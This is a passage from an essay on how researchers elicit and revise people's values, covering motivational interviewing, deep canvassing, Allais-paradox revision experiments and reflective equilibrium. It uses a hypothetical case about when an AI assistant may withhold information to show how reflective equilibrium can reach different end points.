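*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) reports a small trial in which researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up on their drinking and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counselling style, a client-centred style, or a waiting list. Miller and Rose explain in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that the same counsellors used both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients of the need to change and confronted any resistance. In the client-centred style, they listened, reflected back what they heard, and drew out the clients' own concerns.

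Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year, with no significant difference between the styles. But the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (*r* = .65). This large correlation does not show that confrontation caused the drinking, because the researchers randomised only the counselling style and not how often counsellors confronted each client. Counsellors may have confronted the most stubborn drinkers most.

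What clients said during the sessions is more relevant to values. Those who received the client-centred style made about twice as many statements in favour of changing as the other group and showed about half as much resistance. Clients were randomly assigned to a style, so the difference presumably came from the counselling. Someone who read only the transcripts might have concluded that the two groups wanted different things from life.

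Miller and Rose give two reasons to be cautious about treating the client-centred transcripts as the true record and the resistance as a reaction to being pushed. First, their approach, which became known as motivational interviewing, is gentle but not neutral, because it aims to have the client rather than the counsellor "voice the arguments for change". Second, the amount of resistance predicted how much people drank afterwards, but the number of statements in favour of change did not.

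A later analysis of sessions with drug users did find that the strength of clients' commitment to change predicted their behaviour. The linguist Paul Amrhein rated this strength rather than counting clients' remarks. Clients whose commitment grew during the session were more likely to abstain over the following year, and what they said near the end predicted this best. Anyone who challenges a stated value might therefore record how firmly the person commits to the new answer, as well as how many reasons they give for it.

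### Conversations on the doorstep

Political campaigners have developed a similar approach called deep canvassing. Canvassers ask voters about their own experiences and listen without judging, rather than reciting arguments. To reduce prejudice against transgender people, they ask voters to recall a time they were treated as different, then help them relate it to what transgender people face. The political scientist David Broockman told Scientific American that the method is "a kind of theoretical cousin to cognitive behavioral therapy", because voters do most of the thinking.

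Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran their own canvassing experiment after finding serious problems in a celebrated earlier study, which *Science* retracted. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers had conversations of about ten minutes with voters in South Florida. The study covered 501 voters, and a comparison group talked with canvassers about recycling instead. Later online surveys showed that the conversations about transgender people had reduced prejudice for at least three months, by more than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012. PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016) reported that about one voter in ten changed their attitudes.

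The researchers assigned voters to the two groups at random, so ordinary wavering cannot explain the gap. But they measured only the average shift, so they could not identify which voters the conversation had influenced.

Larger studies found a smaller effect. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments about transgender people and unauthorised immigrants, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven US locations. In the experiment comparing types of conversation about immigration, arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. With an effect of that size, a random voter from the treated group would have a friendlier attitude than a random voter from the other group about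 52% of the time.

A lasting change in attitudes does not by itself show that the canvassers revealed what voters already valued. As a partial check, researchers in the 2016 experiment showed voters opposing arguments, and those who had talked about transgender people still gave more support to a law against discrimination. But a brief message is a weaker challenge than a ten-minute conversation with a sympathetic visitor. The researchers did not send equally skilled canvassers to collect stories from voters who felt that such laws had wronged them.

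In a later study, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated the parts of the deep canvassing conversation and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. If this explains how deep canvassing works, the canvasser is supplying something the voter did not have before. It would look more like discovery if it worked by bringing out voters' own memories of unfair treatment.

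That is persuasion, but it could also be fair to the voter. A man who already believes in treating people decently may never have heard what transgender people go through, and the story could show him what his own belief requires. Another man may have changed his answer only because he liked the visitor. The surveys would record the same change for both, although only the first man's change came from values he already held.

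## Showing people contradictions among their own choices

Canvassers bring their own questions and stories, so it is hard to tell how much of a voter's new answer came from the canvasser. Economists and psychologists have tried a simpler challenge. They show a person some of their own choices that conflict and ask what, if anything, should change. Most of this work uses choices between lotteries, because researchers can then say exactly which rule the choices break.

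### Savage changes his answer

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais used a lunch break to put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was presenting a theory of rational choice. Savage later described them with prizes in dollars:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of paying $2,500,000, an 89% chance of paying $500,000 and a 1% chance of paying nothing.
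- Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of paying $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble 4 has a 10% chance of paying $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. In the first pair, a chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of missing out on a large one. In the second pair, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

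These preferences contradict expected utility theory, in which each prize has a fixed value, or utility (*u*), for a person, who picks the gamble with the highest average utility. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

Taking 0.89 *u*($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

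The same steps applied to the preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 give the opposite inequality, so no set of utilities fits both preferences.

Savage defended his theory with what he called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is deciding whether to buy some property before a presidential election. If he would buy it knowing that the Republican will win, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it without waiting for the result. To apply the principle to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined someone drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

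| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. On those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage decided he would rather have the $500,000, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

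Savage compared this to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and feels he may as well have a radio installed, for a total of $2,228.41. The man then reflects that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, and realises his mistake. But Savage does not explain why the man should trust the second thought over the first, when he could equally conclude that he is too stingy about radios.

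Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, break Savage's change of mind into four steps:

1. Allais's wording prompts an immediate preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. The ticket table prompts another immediate preference, for the $500,000 if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up.
3. From this, Savage reasons by the sure-thing principle that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.
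4. He now has two opposite preferences, and the one for Gamble 4 disappears.

Only the third step is reasoning. On the philosopher John Broome's account, which the analysis follows, people can reason their way to a new attitude but not to the absence of an old one. So Savage's preference for Gamble 4 had to fade by itself, and his reasoning does not explain why that preference faded rather than another. His new preference also began as a gut reaction to a table that draws attention to the difference between a 1% chance of nothing and no such chance. Allais's wording draws attention to the difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing, which feels much smaller. If Savage had trusted his preference for Gamble 4 instead, the same principle would have led him to give up Gamble 1 for Gamble 2.

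Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage did reason his way to following his own principle, but that his example gives economists no way to tell which of someone else's conflicting choices is the mistake. Savage was also unusual because he had a theory to defend.

### Letting people change either side

In 1968, the decision researcher K. R. MacCrimmon talked people through their violations of such principles and let them revise their choices. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews about bets, it is hard to know how much the interviewer contributed. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a more even-handed test in 1974. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of Allais's problem, then had each read an argument against their choice. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When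 they chose again, the most common pattern was still to break the principle, but the sample was too small to show much more.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, worried that people might change their choices out of embarrassment when an expert explains a rule they have broken, so they had people choose the rules for themselves. In the first part of the experiment, 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, looked at diagrams of six standard rules, or axioms, of rational choice. Under one of them, transitivity, anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. People could have a choice made for them according to a rule, possibly for real money, or make the choice themselves.

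Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time. The researchers had mixed in the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick C over A, and participants selected those only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the axioms in them. Those who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time).

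The last part was a neutral revision stage, in which people could change any side of a conflict or leave it alone, and nothing on the screen favoured one response. The researchers showed people each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it, and explained that following the rule would have led to different choices. Across 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people wanted to correct.

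The opposite rules provide a check on this. When people selected one of these rules and then broke it, those who resolved the conflict usually did so by dropping the rule. But in 20% of these conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit a rule that makes no sense. Confusion, or a wish to obey any rule they had picked, may also explain some of the changes in favour of the axioms.

The check matters most for the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A after each is mixed with the same third lottery. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% of conflicts. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices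 than to drop the axiom (36% against 17%), while those above average did each about equally often. These results don't suggest that people come to see breaking independence as an error when they reflect on it.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. Some people were probably too tired to resolve them. In a version where choosing without a rule cost $1, people selected more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. But a person can also want to keep both a general rule and a preference that conflicts with it in one case.

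### What a second look changes

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people only their conflicting choices, to avoid tiring them further, so they could not tell how often people would have changed choices that already agreed. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, compared how often people changed each kind of choice. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. The same investments appeared in different forms, for example as one 50% chance followed by another, or as a single lottery with the 25% chances already worked out.

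The researchers then showed students pairs of their answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way both times. About half the pairs were already consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of consistent ones. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

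A second look alone therefore changed very little, much as people rarely changed their minds when Boerstler and colleagues asked them to confirm who should get a kidney. A demand effect is still possible, because asking students whether two answers should match suggests to them that the answers should, and students whose answers already matched had no reason to respond to that hint.

Two other results suggest that the students were not making their answers more consistent just to please the researchers. First, their inconsistencies on one rule did not fall at all. They still chose differently depending on whether the screen showed, greyed out, events that could have happened but had not. Second, the revisions made their answers more consistent without making them noticeably more cautious or more daring on average, although the estimate of this average change was imprecise.

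### Arguing against everyone

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. Each person made 30 choices between lotteries, including the two in a version of Allais's problem, knowing that one choice would decide their payment. The researchers then showed each person their two Allais answers and an argument against them. The 60 people who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument, and the 87 who had followed it read Allais's. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers and that nobody had to follow the economists' advice. Everyone then chose again.

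| | Followed the principle after the argument | Broke it after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first (87) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first (60) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people breaking Savage's principle barely changed, from 60 to 61 of 147, or about 41% both times. But only 28 people broke it both times, while 65 switched between following it and breaking it. The stable total is therefore not evidence that a steady minority of people reject the principle.

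The steady total follows from the two switching rates. Suppose a share *v* of people break the principle. Savage's argument wins over 32 of every 60 of them (53.3%), and Allais's argument wins over 33 of every 87 of the others (37.9%). After one round of arguments, the share breaking the principle is

*v*′ = (1 − 0.533)*v* + 0.379(1 − *v*)

The share stays the same when as many people leave as join, which means that 0.533*v* = 0.379(1 − *v*), or

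*v* = 0.379/(0.379 + 0.533) ≈ 0.416

This is about 42%, and the group happened to start at 41%. At the same rates, 38% would have ended up breaking the principle if everyone had first followed it, and 47% if everyone had first broken it. The total would have ended up near 42% from any starting point, so its steadiness does not show how many people have a settled view.

The results would have depended on which argument the researchers presented. If they had presented only Savage's, and nobody else had changed their mind, violations would have fallen from 41% to 19%, and people would have seemed to be correcting their errors. With only Allais's argument, violations would have risen to 63%, and people would have seemed to be discovering that they had never believed in the principle.

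This experiment cannot show whether the arguments revealed people's answers or manufactured them, because each person read only one argument, chosen according to their first answer. A two-direction test would assign people to the opposing arguments at random. Perhaps many first answers were careless, and the arguments helped people find the side they really agreed with. Or perhaps people had no settled view and went along with the last good argument they read.

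The researchers had no group that simply chose again, so we don't know how many people would have switched without any argument. Such switching can be common. Another of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms is that a person should always make the same choice between the same two lotteries, and 46% of those who selected it broke it. Those lotteries were likely to produce inconsistency, so the figure does not carry over to Osnabrück, but it shows why the study there needed a group that chose again without hearing an argument.

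Wavering cannot explain all the switches, because they mostly went one way. People can break the principle in Allais's problem in two ways. They can choose as Savage did, which is the pattern Allais defended, or they can do the reverse, taking the risky gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second. Before people read the arguments, violations split fairly evenly between the two. But of the 33 people who started breaking the principle after reading Allais's argument, 31 chose the pattern he defended. Random switching should have produced far more of the reverse pattern.

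The researchers also doubted that people were switching just to please them. Of the people who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to the pattern it defended, compared with only 36% of those who read Allais's. If people had only wanted to please, both groups should have switched equally often. This is weak evidence, because the groups differed from the start. Half of the 32 people who switched to Savage's principle had begun with the reverse pattern, for which nobody seems to have a good argument. Better evidence comes from an unpublished doctoral thesis at the same university. People who read both arguments, and so had no obvious way to please the experimenter, switched about as often as those who read only the opposing one.

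The researchers concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, since 31 people switched from following the principle to his pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But far more people had followed the principle to begin with. The published totals imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded at least 38% of them, while Allais's persuaded 36% of those who started with the principle.

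The clearest change was that the reverse pattern became rare. After the arguments, only 11 people chose it, compared with 50 who chose Allais's pattern. People seem ready to drop a choice they can find no reason for. That may be the best argument for calling a violation a mistake, but it does not apply when there are good reasons on both sides.

### Mistakes or intentions

Two studies from 2026 re-examined Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, checking whether people changed their choices to fit each axiom more often than to fit its opposite. People clearly did so for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the latter, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available.

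Bayle and colleagues then tested this second axiom online with 451 people. Those who had selected the axiom and broken it changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment. The online participants may not have been paying close attention, since 51% of them selected the opposite rule.

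The original experiment had too little data to settle the question for some of the other four axioms. It produced only seven conflicts with the opposite of one axiom and eight with the opposite of another. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but don't notice violations of complicated ones. They also interpret persistent violations of independence as a sign that people reject that axiom. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because people who can't see that they have broken a rule haven't rejected it.

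Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 237 people on four axioms, for 948 cases in total. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up neither endorsing nor following it. About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these two groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases, the person had not violated the axiom.

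"Intentional" may be too strong a word, because only 29% of the people in these cases had changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment. The rest had never selected it and left things as they were, which could be a considered refusal or a lack of interest.

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out of their own data, the intentional share of clear violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%. Branch independence, which people are tempted to break in Allais's problem, says that changing a prize two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. For that axiom, the share fell from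 91% to 63%.

The same point helps reconcile the Ohio and Osnabrück results. In Ohio, Nielsen and Rehbeck never challenged people whose choices already followed the axioms. Among the people in Osnabrück who had broken the sure-thing principle, 53% came to accept it, which is not far from the 47% of conflicts in Ohio that people resolved by changing their choices. The results look contradictory mainly because the Osnabrück researchers also argued with people who had followed the principle.

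Herweg and colleagues made other changes whose effects are harder to separate. They left out the absurd opposite rules, whose presence may have made the axioms look sensible by comparison, and people selected the axioms only 61% of the time. For each axiom, they also showed people all their relevant choices together, including those that followed the axiom.

Finally, the researchers laid out the lotteries so that people could see a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first had a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The first therefore offered better odds, but for 20 of the 100 numbers the computer might draw, it paid nothing while the second paid €30, so a person who hates regret might take the second. With layouts like this, 52% of people chose the worse lottery at least once in two such pairs. When another 112 people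 saw only a list of the prizes and chances, nobody did. The list also changed how often people broke the other three axioms, with the share who broke transitivity at least once rising from 28% to 45%. But most clear violations of these three axioms were intentional with either layout.

### From lotteries to moral and political values

None of these experiments asked about moral or political values, and their switching rates probably do not apply to such values. Most people have no long-held views about a 10% chance of winning a prize, so a short argument can easily sway them. Stanley and colleagues found that reading reasons against a moral decision made people only slightly more likely to reverse it, whereas 44% of the people in Osnabrück changed sides. On political questions that people have hardly thought about, the rates may be closer to those for lotteries.

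It is also harder to establish that two moral judgements conflict. Anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle has to admit that Savage's first answers broke it. But suppose the woman who said that an AI assistant should always tell the whole truth also says that it may hold something back from a dying patient. She can reply that she wasn't thinking of such patients when she said "always". To show her a contradiction, the researcher first has to persuade her that the dying patient doesn't differ from other people in any way that matters, which is already an argument for one side. Savage's ticket table likewise favoured one side, because it made two pairs of gambles look alike by hiding what had made them feel different.

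Political views raise the same difficulty. A voter who wants lower taxes and more money for schools contradicts herself only if the money cannot come from somewhere else, and she may have views about where else it could come from.

The neutral revision stage carries over better than the numbers do, and the experiments suggest how to improve it. The woman should see some pairs of answers that already agree, so that she doesn't take every pair as a hint that she made a mistake. People who never accepted her rule about honesty should stay in the results, and people whose answers already fit the rule should be challenged too.

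If a participant doesn't resolve the contradiction, the researcher should record both answers and ask her why. She may be tired of the questions, or she may, for example, care about both honesty and sparing people fear and refuse to give up either. Pressing her until she picks one would make the two cases look the same.

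## Reflective equilibrium

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people resolve a contradiction by changing either a rule or the choices that broke it. Moral philosophers treat their own views in much the same way, but they keep going until nothing conflicts. They call the state they are aiming for reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when their judgements about cases agree with their general principles, after they have adjusted each to the other. The method has the same name:

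1. Collect the person's considered judgements, meaning those they made in good conditions for thinking.
2. Propose principles that account for these judgements.
3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgements.
4. Revise whichever side the person is more willing to give up.
5. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

Socrates usually wanted people to give up the claim they had started with. Here they can give up anything, at any stage.

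### From logic to ethics

As Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), the philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain what justifies the rules of logic. He argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that good rules are those that fit the particular inferences we accept, and good inferences are those that fit the rules we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circularity virtuous.

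John Rawls had proposed something similar for ethics in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). He wanted principles that would reproduce the considered judgements of competent judges, by which he meant informed, reasonable and sympathetic people. A judgement counted only if the judge felt certain of it, had nothing to gain from it and had not reached it by consciously applying a principle. It also had to be stable, meaning that competent judges had decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. Many of the survey answers that Converse collected would have failed that test.

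Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he still wanted to discard judgements that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes Joseph Raz's objection that low confidence in a judgement may lead us to reject it later but is no reason to ignore it from the start. For example, someone with far-right convictions might feel a faint, hesitant attraction to equality, and Rawls's filter would remove it before any principle could support it. Raz's approach seems better for anyone gathering values.

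Rawls also distinguished two versions of the method, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979). In narrow reflective equilibrium, people find the principles that best fit their initial judgements and make only minor corrections to those judgements. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about matters such as psychology or what a person is. Any of this may lead them to change their judgements completely.

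Daniels required the background theories to have some support of their own. The woman who wants an AI assistant to spare a dying patient the worst details might believe that bad news harms the dying. If she believes this only because she already thinks the assistant should keep quiet, her theory adds no support to her case.

The narrow version is better suited to recording what someone already values, because it stays close to what they said. The wide version may give them better values, but someone has to choose the arguments. Rawls thought that ideally a person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but admitted that nobody could. His book compares his theory with a few familiar rivals. In an interview, the researcher would probably choose which principles and arguments the person considers, and could influence the result that way without saying anything unfair.

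### One person, two end points

Suppose the woman now makes four judgements about what an AI assistant should do:

- It may leave out grim details that a dying patient has not asked about.
- It must not tell a dying patient that he will recover, even if he would love to hear it.
- It may tell a wife that her husband has no plans for Saturday when he is organising her surprise party.
- It must warn someone buying a used car that the brakes are faulty, even if the buyer does not ask.

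She starts with the principle she reached earlier, "never lie, but you need not say everything."

In round 1, the principle conflicts with her judgement about the party. She likes surprise parties, so she changes the principle to "handle the truth as the person you are talking to would want."

**Round 2.** The new principle fits her judgements about the party and the unasked-for details. It also fits her judgement about the brakes, since any buyer would want to know about them. But it allows the assistant to tell a patient that he will recover if that is what he wants to hear. Since the principle explains her other three judgements so well, she gives up her judgement about the patient.

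In round 3, she tries a new case: a retired man has written a dull memoir for his own pleasure and wants to hear that it is good. Under her principle, the assistant may praise it. She had no view about this before and accepts the result, so her principle and her judgments no longer conflict.

Now suppose that in the first round she keeps the principle and gives up her judgement about the party, deciding instead that the assistant should say it cannot discuss the husband's plans. In the second round, she notices that her principle would let the assistant keep quiet about the brakes, so she adds "unless silence would put someone in danger." In the third, she decides that the assistant should find something in the memoir that it can honestly praise. Her principle and her judgements are consistent this time too.

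She has given up one of her four judgements each time, and both sets of views are consistent. But one set allows lies to anyone who would welcome them, and the other allows none. If she was equally sure about the party and the patient at the start, we can't tell from her commitments which set is closer to her values, and a small hint from the researcher in the first round could have determined which one she reached.

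### Scoring an equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into a formal model. A simulated person has a set of commitments, *C*, and a theory, *T*, which consists of one or more principles. Both are made up of sentences from a fixed list, and the model specifies which sentences imply which others. The person starts with commitments *C*₀ and tries to maximise a score:

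*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> *A*(*C*, *T*) + α<sub>S</sub> *S*(*T*) + α<sub>F</sub> *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

The three weights (α) add up to 1, and each of the other terms is at most 1:

- Account, *A*, measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. The penalty *d* rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has taken no position.
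- Systematicity, *S*, rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. For a theory with *p* principles that implies *m* sentences, including the principles themselves, it equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)².
- Faithfulness, *F*, measures how much of the starting position survives. It equals 1 − (*k*/*N*)², where *k* is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

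The simulated person first picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and alternates until neither changes. The score never falls, and the process always stops.

One of the examples, which has seven sentences, resembles the woman's predicament. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The person starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7. A theory that accounts for all five has to list each as a separate principle, and scores about 0.82 with the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness). Adopting sentence 1 as the only principle means reversing 6 and dropping 7, but scores about 0.99. Adopting sentence 2 instead means reversing 4 and dropping 3, and scores exactly the same, so the program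 chooses between them at random.

The method strongly favours systematicity. In this example, either one-principle theory beats the theory that keeps everything unless faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues do not claim that their weights are right, and they point out that critics who call the method too conservative are objecting to a particular choice of weights rather than to the method itself. For someone trying to learn what a person values, a weight of 0.10 on that person's starting commitments looks very low. The woman may not care whether her views follow from a single principle. If only the researcher cares about that, the woman could end up giving up values she holds for the sake of elegance.

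Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of cases, it stopped at a state with the highest possible score for that starting point. In 75% of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which the researchers call a full equilibrium. When they kept the starting commitments from their examples and varied the weights, 88% of the end points had the highest possible score.

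People can end up in different places even with high scores. Later simulations with the same model used 26,000 starting points across many randomly generated sets of arguments. About half led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. But when two simulated people started from different commitments about the same subject, and each could reach only one full equilibrium, they reached the same one 27% of the time.

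The process brought the simulated people closer together. In only 7% of pairs could someone hold both starting positions without contradiction, compared with 31% for the end points. When the researcher ran the process from every possible set of commitments about a subject, hundreds of starting points typically led to only about 22 different equilibria. Even so, for every sentence on every list, some simulated people ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

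Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Both models show that people can reach different equilibria without anyone making a mistake. They don't show how often real people would diverge, because real people talk to each other and hold some commitments much more firmly than others.

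### Discovery or construction?

Philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium uncovers views people already hold or creates new ones. Rawls first aimed to describe people's sense of justice, which suggests that he wanted to discover something already in them. In 1974 he called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Yet he also thought that a person's sense of justice might change radically during the process, in which case the method would be doing more than describing it.

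Rawls later defended a form of constructivism in which principles of justice are the ones free and equal citizens would reach through a suitable procedure. He claimed only that such principles were objective enough for politics. Realists such as David Brink think moral truths exist independently of any procedure, and that coherence among a person's moral judgements and other beliefs is evidence of those truths. If the realists are right, at least one of the woman's two end points is mistaken. A constructivist could accept both, unless the procedure rules one out.

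Settling this dispute about what is right would not show which end point is hers. A suggestion from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon helps more with that. When two people reach different equilibria, he thinks they should return to the point where they diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. The woman could do this with her own two routes, which diverge at the surprise party. If she sees where each revision leads and still prefers one, she has a better reason for it than she had in the first round. If she still has no preference, her existing values probably do not determine the answer, and whatever she settles on will be a constructed preference.

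Most of this work is about a philosopher thinking alone, but some researchers have applied the method to other people's views. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit discussed their theory of social disadvantage with interviewees, including disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised it in response. Alice Baderin would take only the public's judgements about particular cases and leave the theorising to philosophers, since ordinary people may have no general principles, or conflicting ones. Her approach requires less of the public but loses the mutual adjustment, because the philosopher revises the principles while the people who supplied the judgements never find out what those judgements imply.

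### Why trust the starting judgements?

Richard Brandt objected that feeling sure of a moral judgement does not make it credible, so a person could reach equilibrium and hold nothing but a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. Under the method, that judgement must count as a starting point, and the person may still hold it at equilibrium.

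Defenders reply that justification comes mostly from the process, since a judgement has to survive comparison with everything else the person believes. They also say that removing unreasonable judgements in advance would require the moral theory that the method is supposed to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the random killer to a scientist who follows the usual procedures but is so committed to creationism that he still reaches absurd conclusions. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone carried out the method conscientiously without accepting that their conclusions are justified. This seems right, but it implies that equilibrium alone does not justify much.

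Brandt's objection matters less if the aim is to find out what a person values, whether or not those values are good. An accurate account of the random killer's values should include the killing. But a version of the objection still applies if some of the starting judgements were non-attitudes, meaning answers the person gave more or less at random. The method would then build a consistent system on those answers, and the result would look the same as a system built on real attitudes. This is another reason to ask people for their judgements again before trying to systematise them.

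Peter Singer thinks that many of our judgements about cases are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. He argues that we recoil more from killing someone with our hands than from diverting a runaway trolley because our ancestors could do the first, while the second has been possible only for the last century or two. Defenders of the wide version answer that a person can take this argument into account and revise their judgements. Singer complains that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely accepts this, but says the method still rules out declaring in advance that one kind of judgement is beyond question or doesn't count. His reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't help the woman decide whether to give up the party or the principle.

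Goodman's original version faces a similar objection. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett used psychological evidence to argue that his account would count plainly invalid rules of inference as justified. For instance, many people believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely (the gambler's fallacy), and some would still believe it after thinking it over. They proposed using experts' considered views instead, though Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of good reasoning. In ethics, the obvious experts are moral philosophers, and researchers have tested whether their judgements are steadier than other people's.

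### Order effects among philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch about as harshly. Those who saw Switch first were more willing to accept it, but many still condemned Push. The order affected philosophers as much as it affected non-philosophers.

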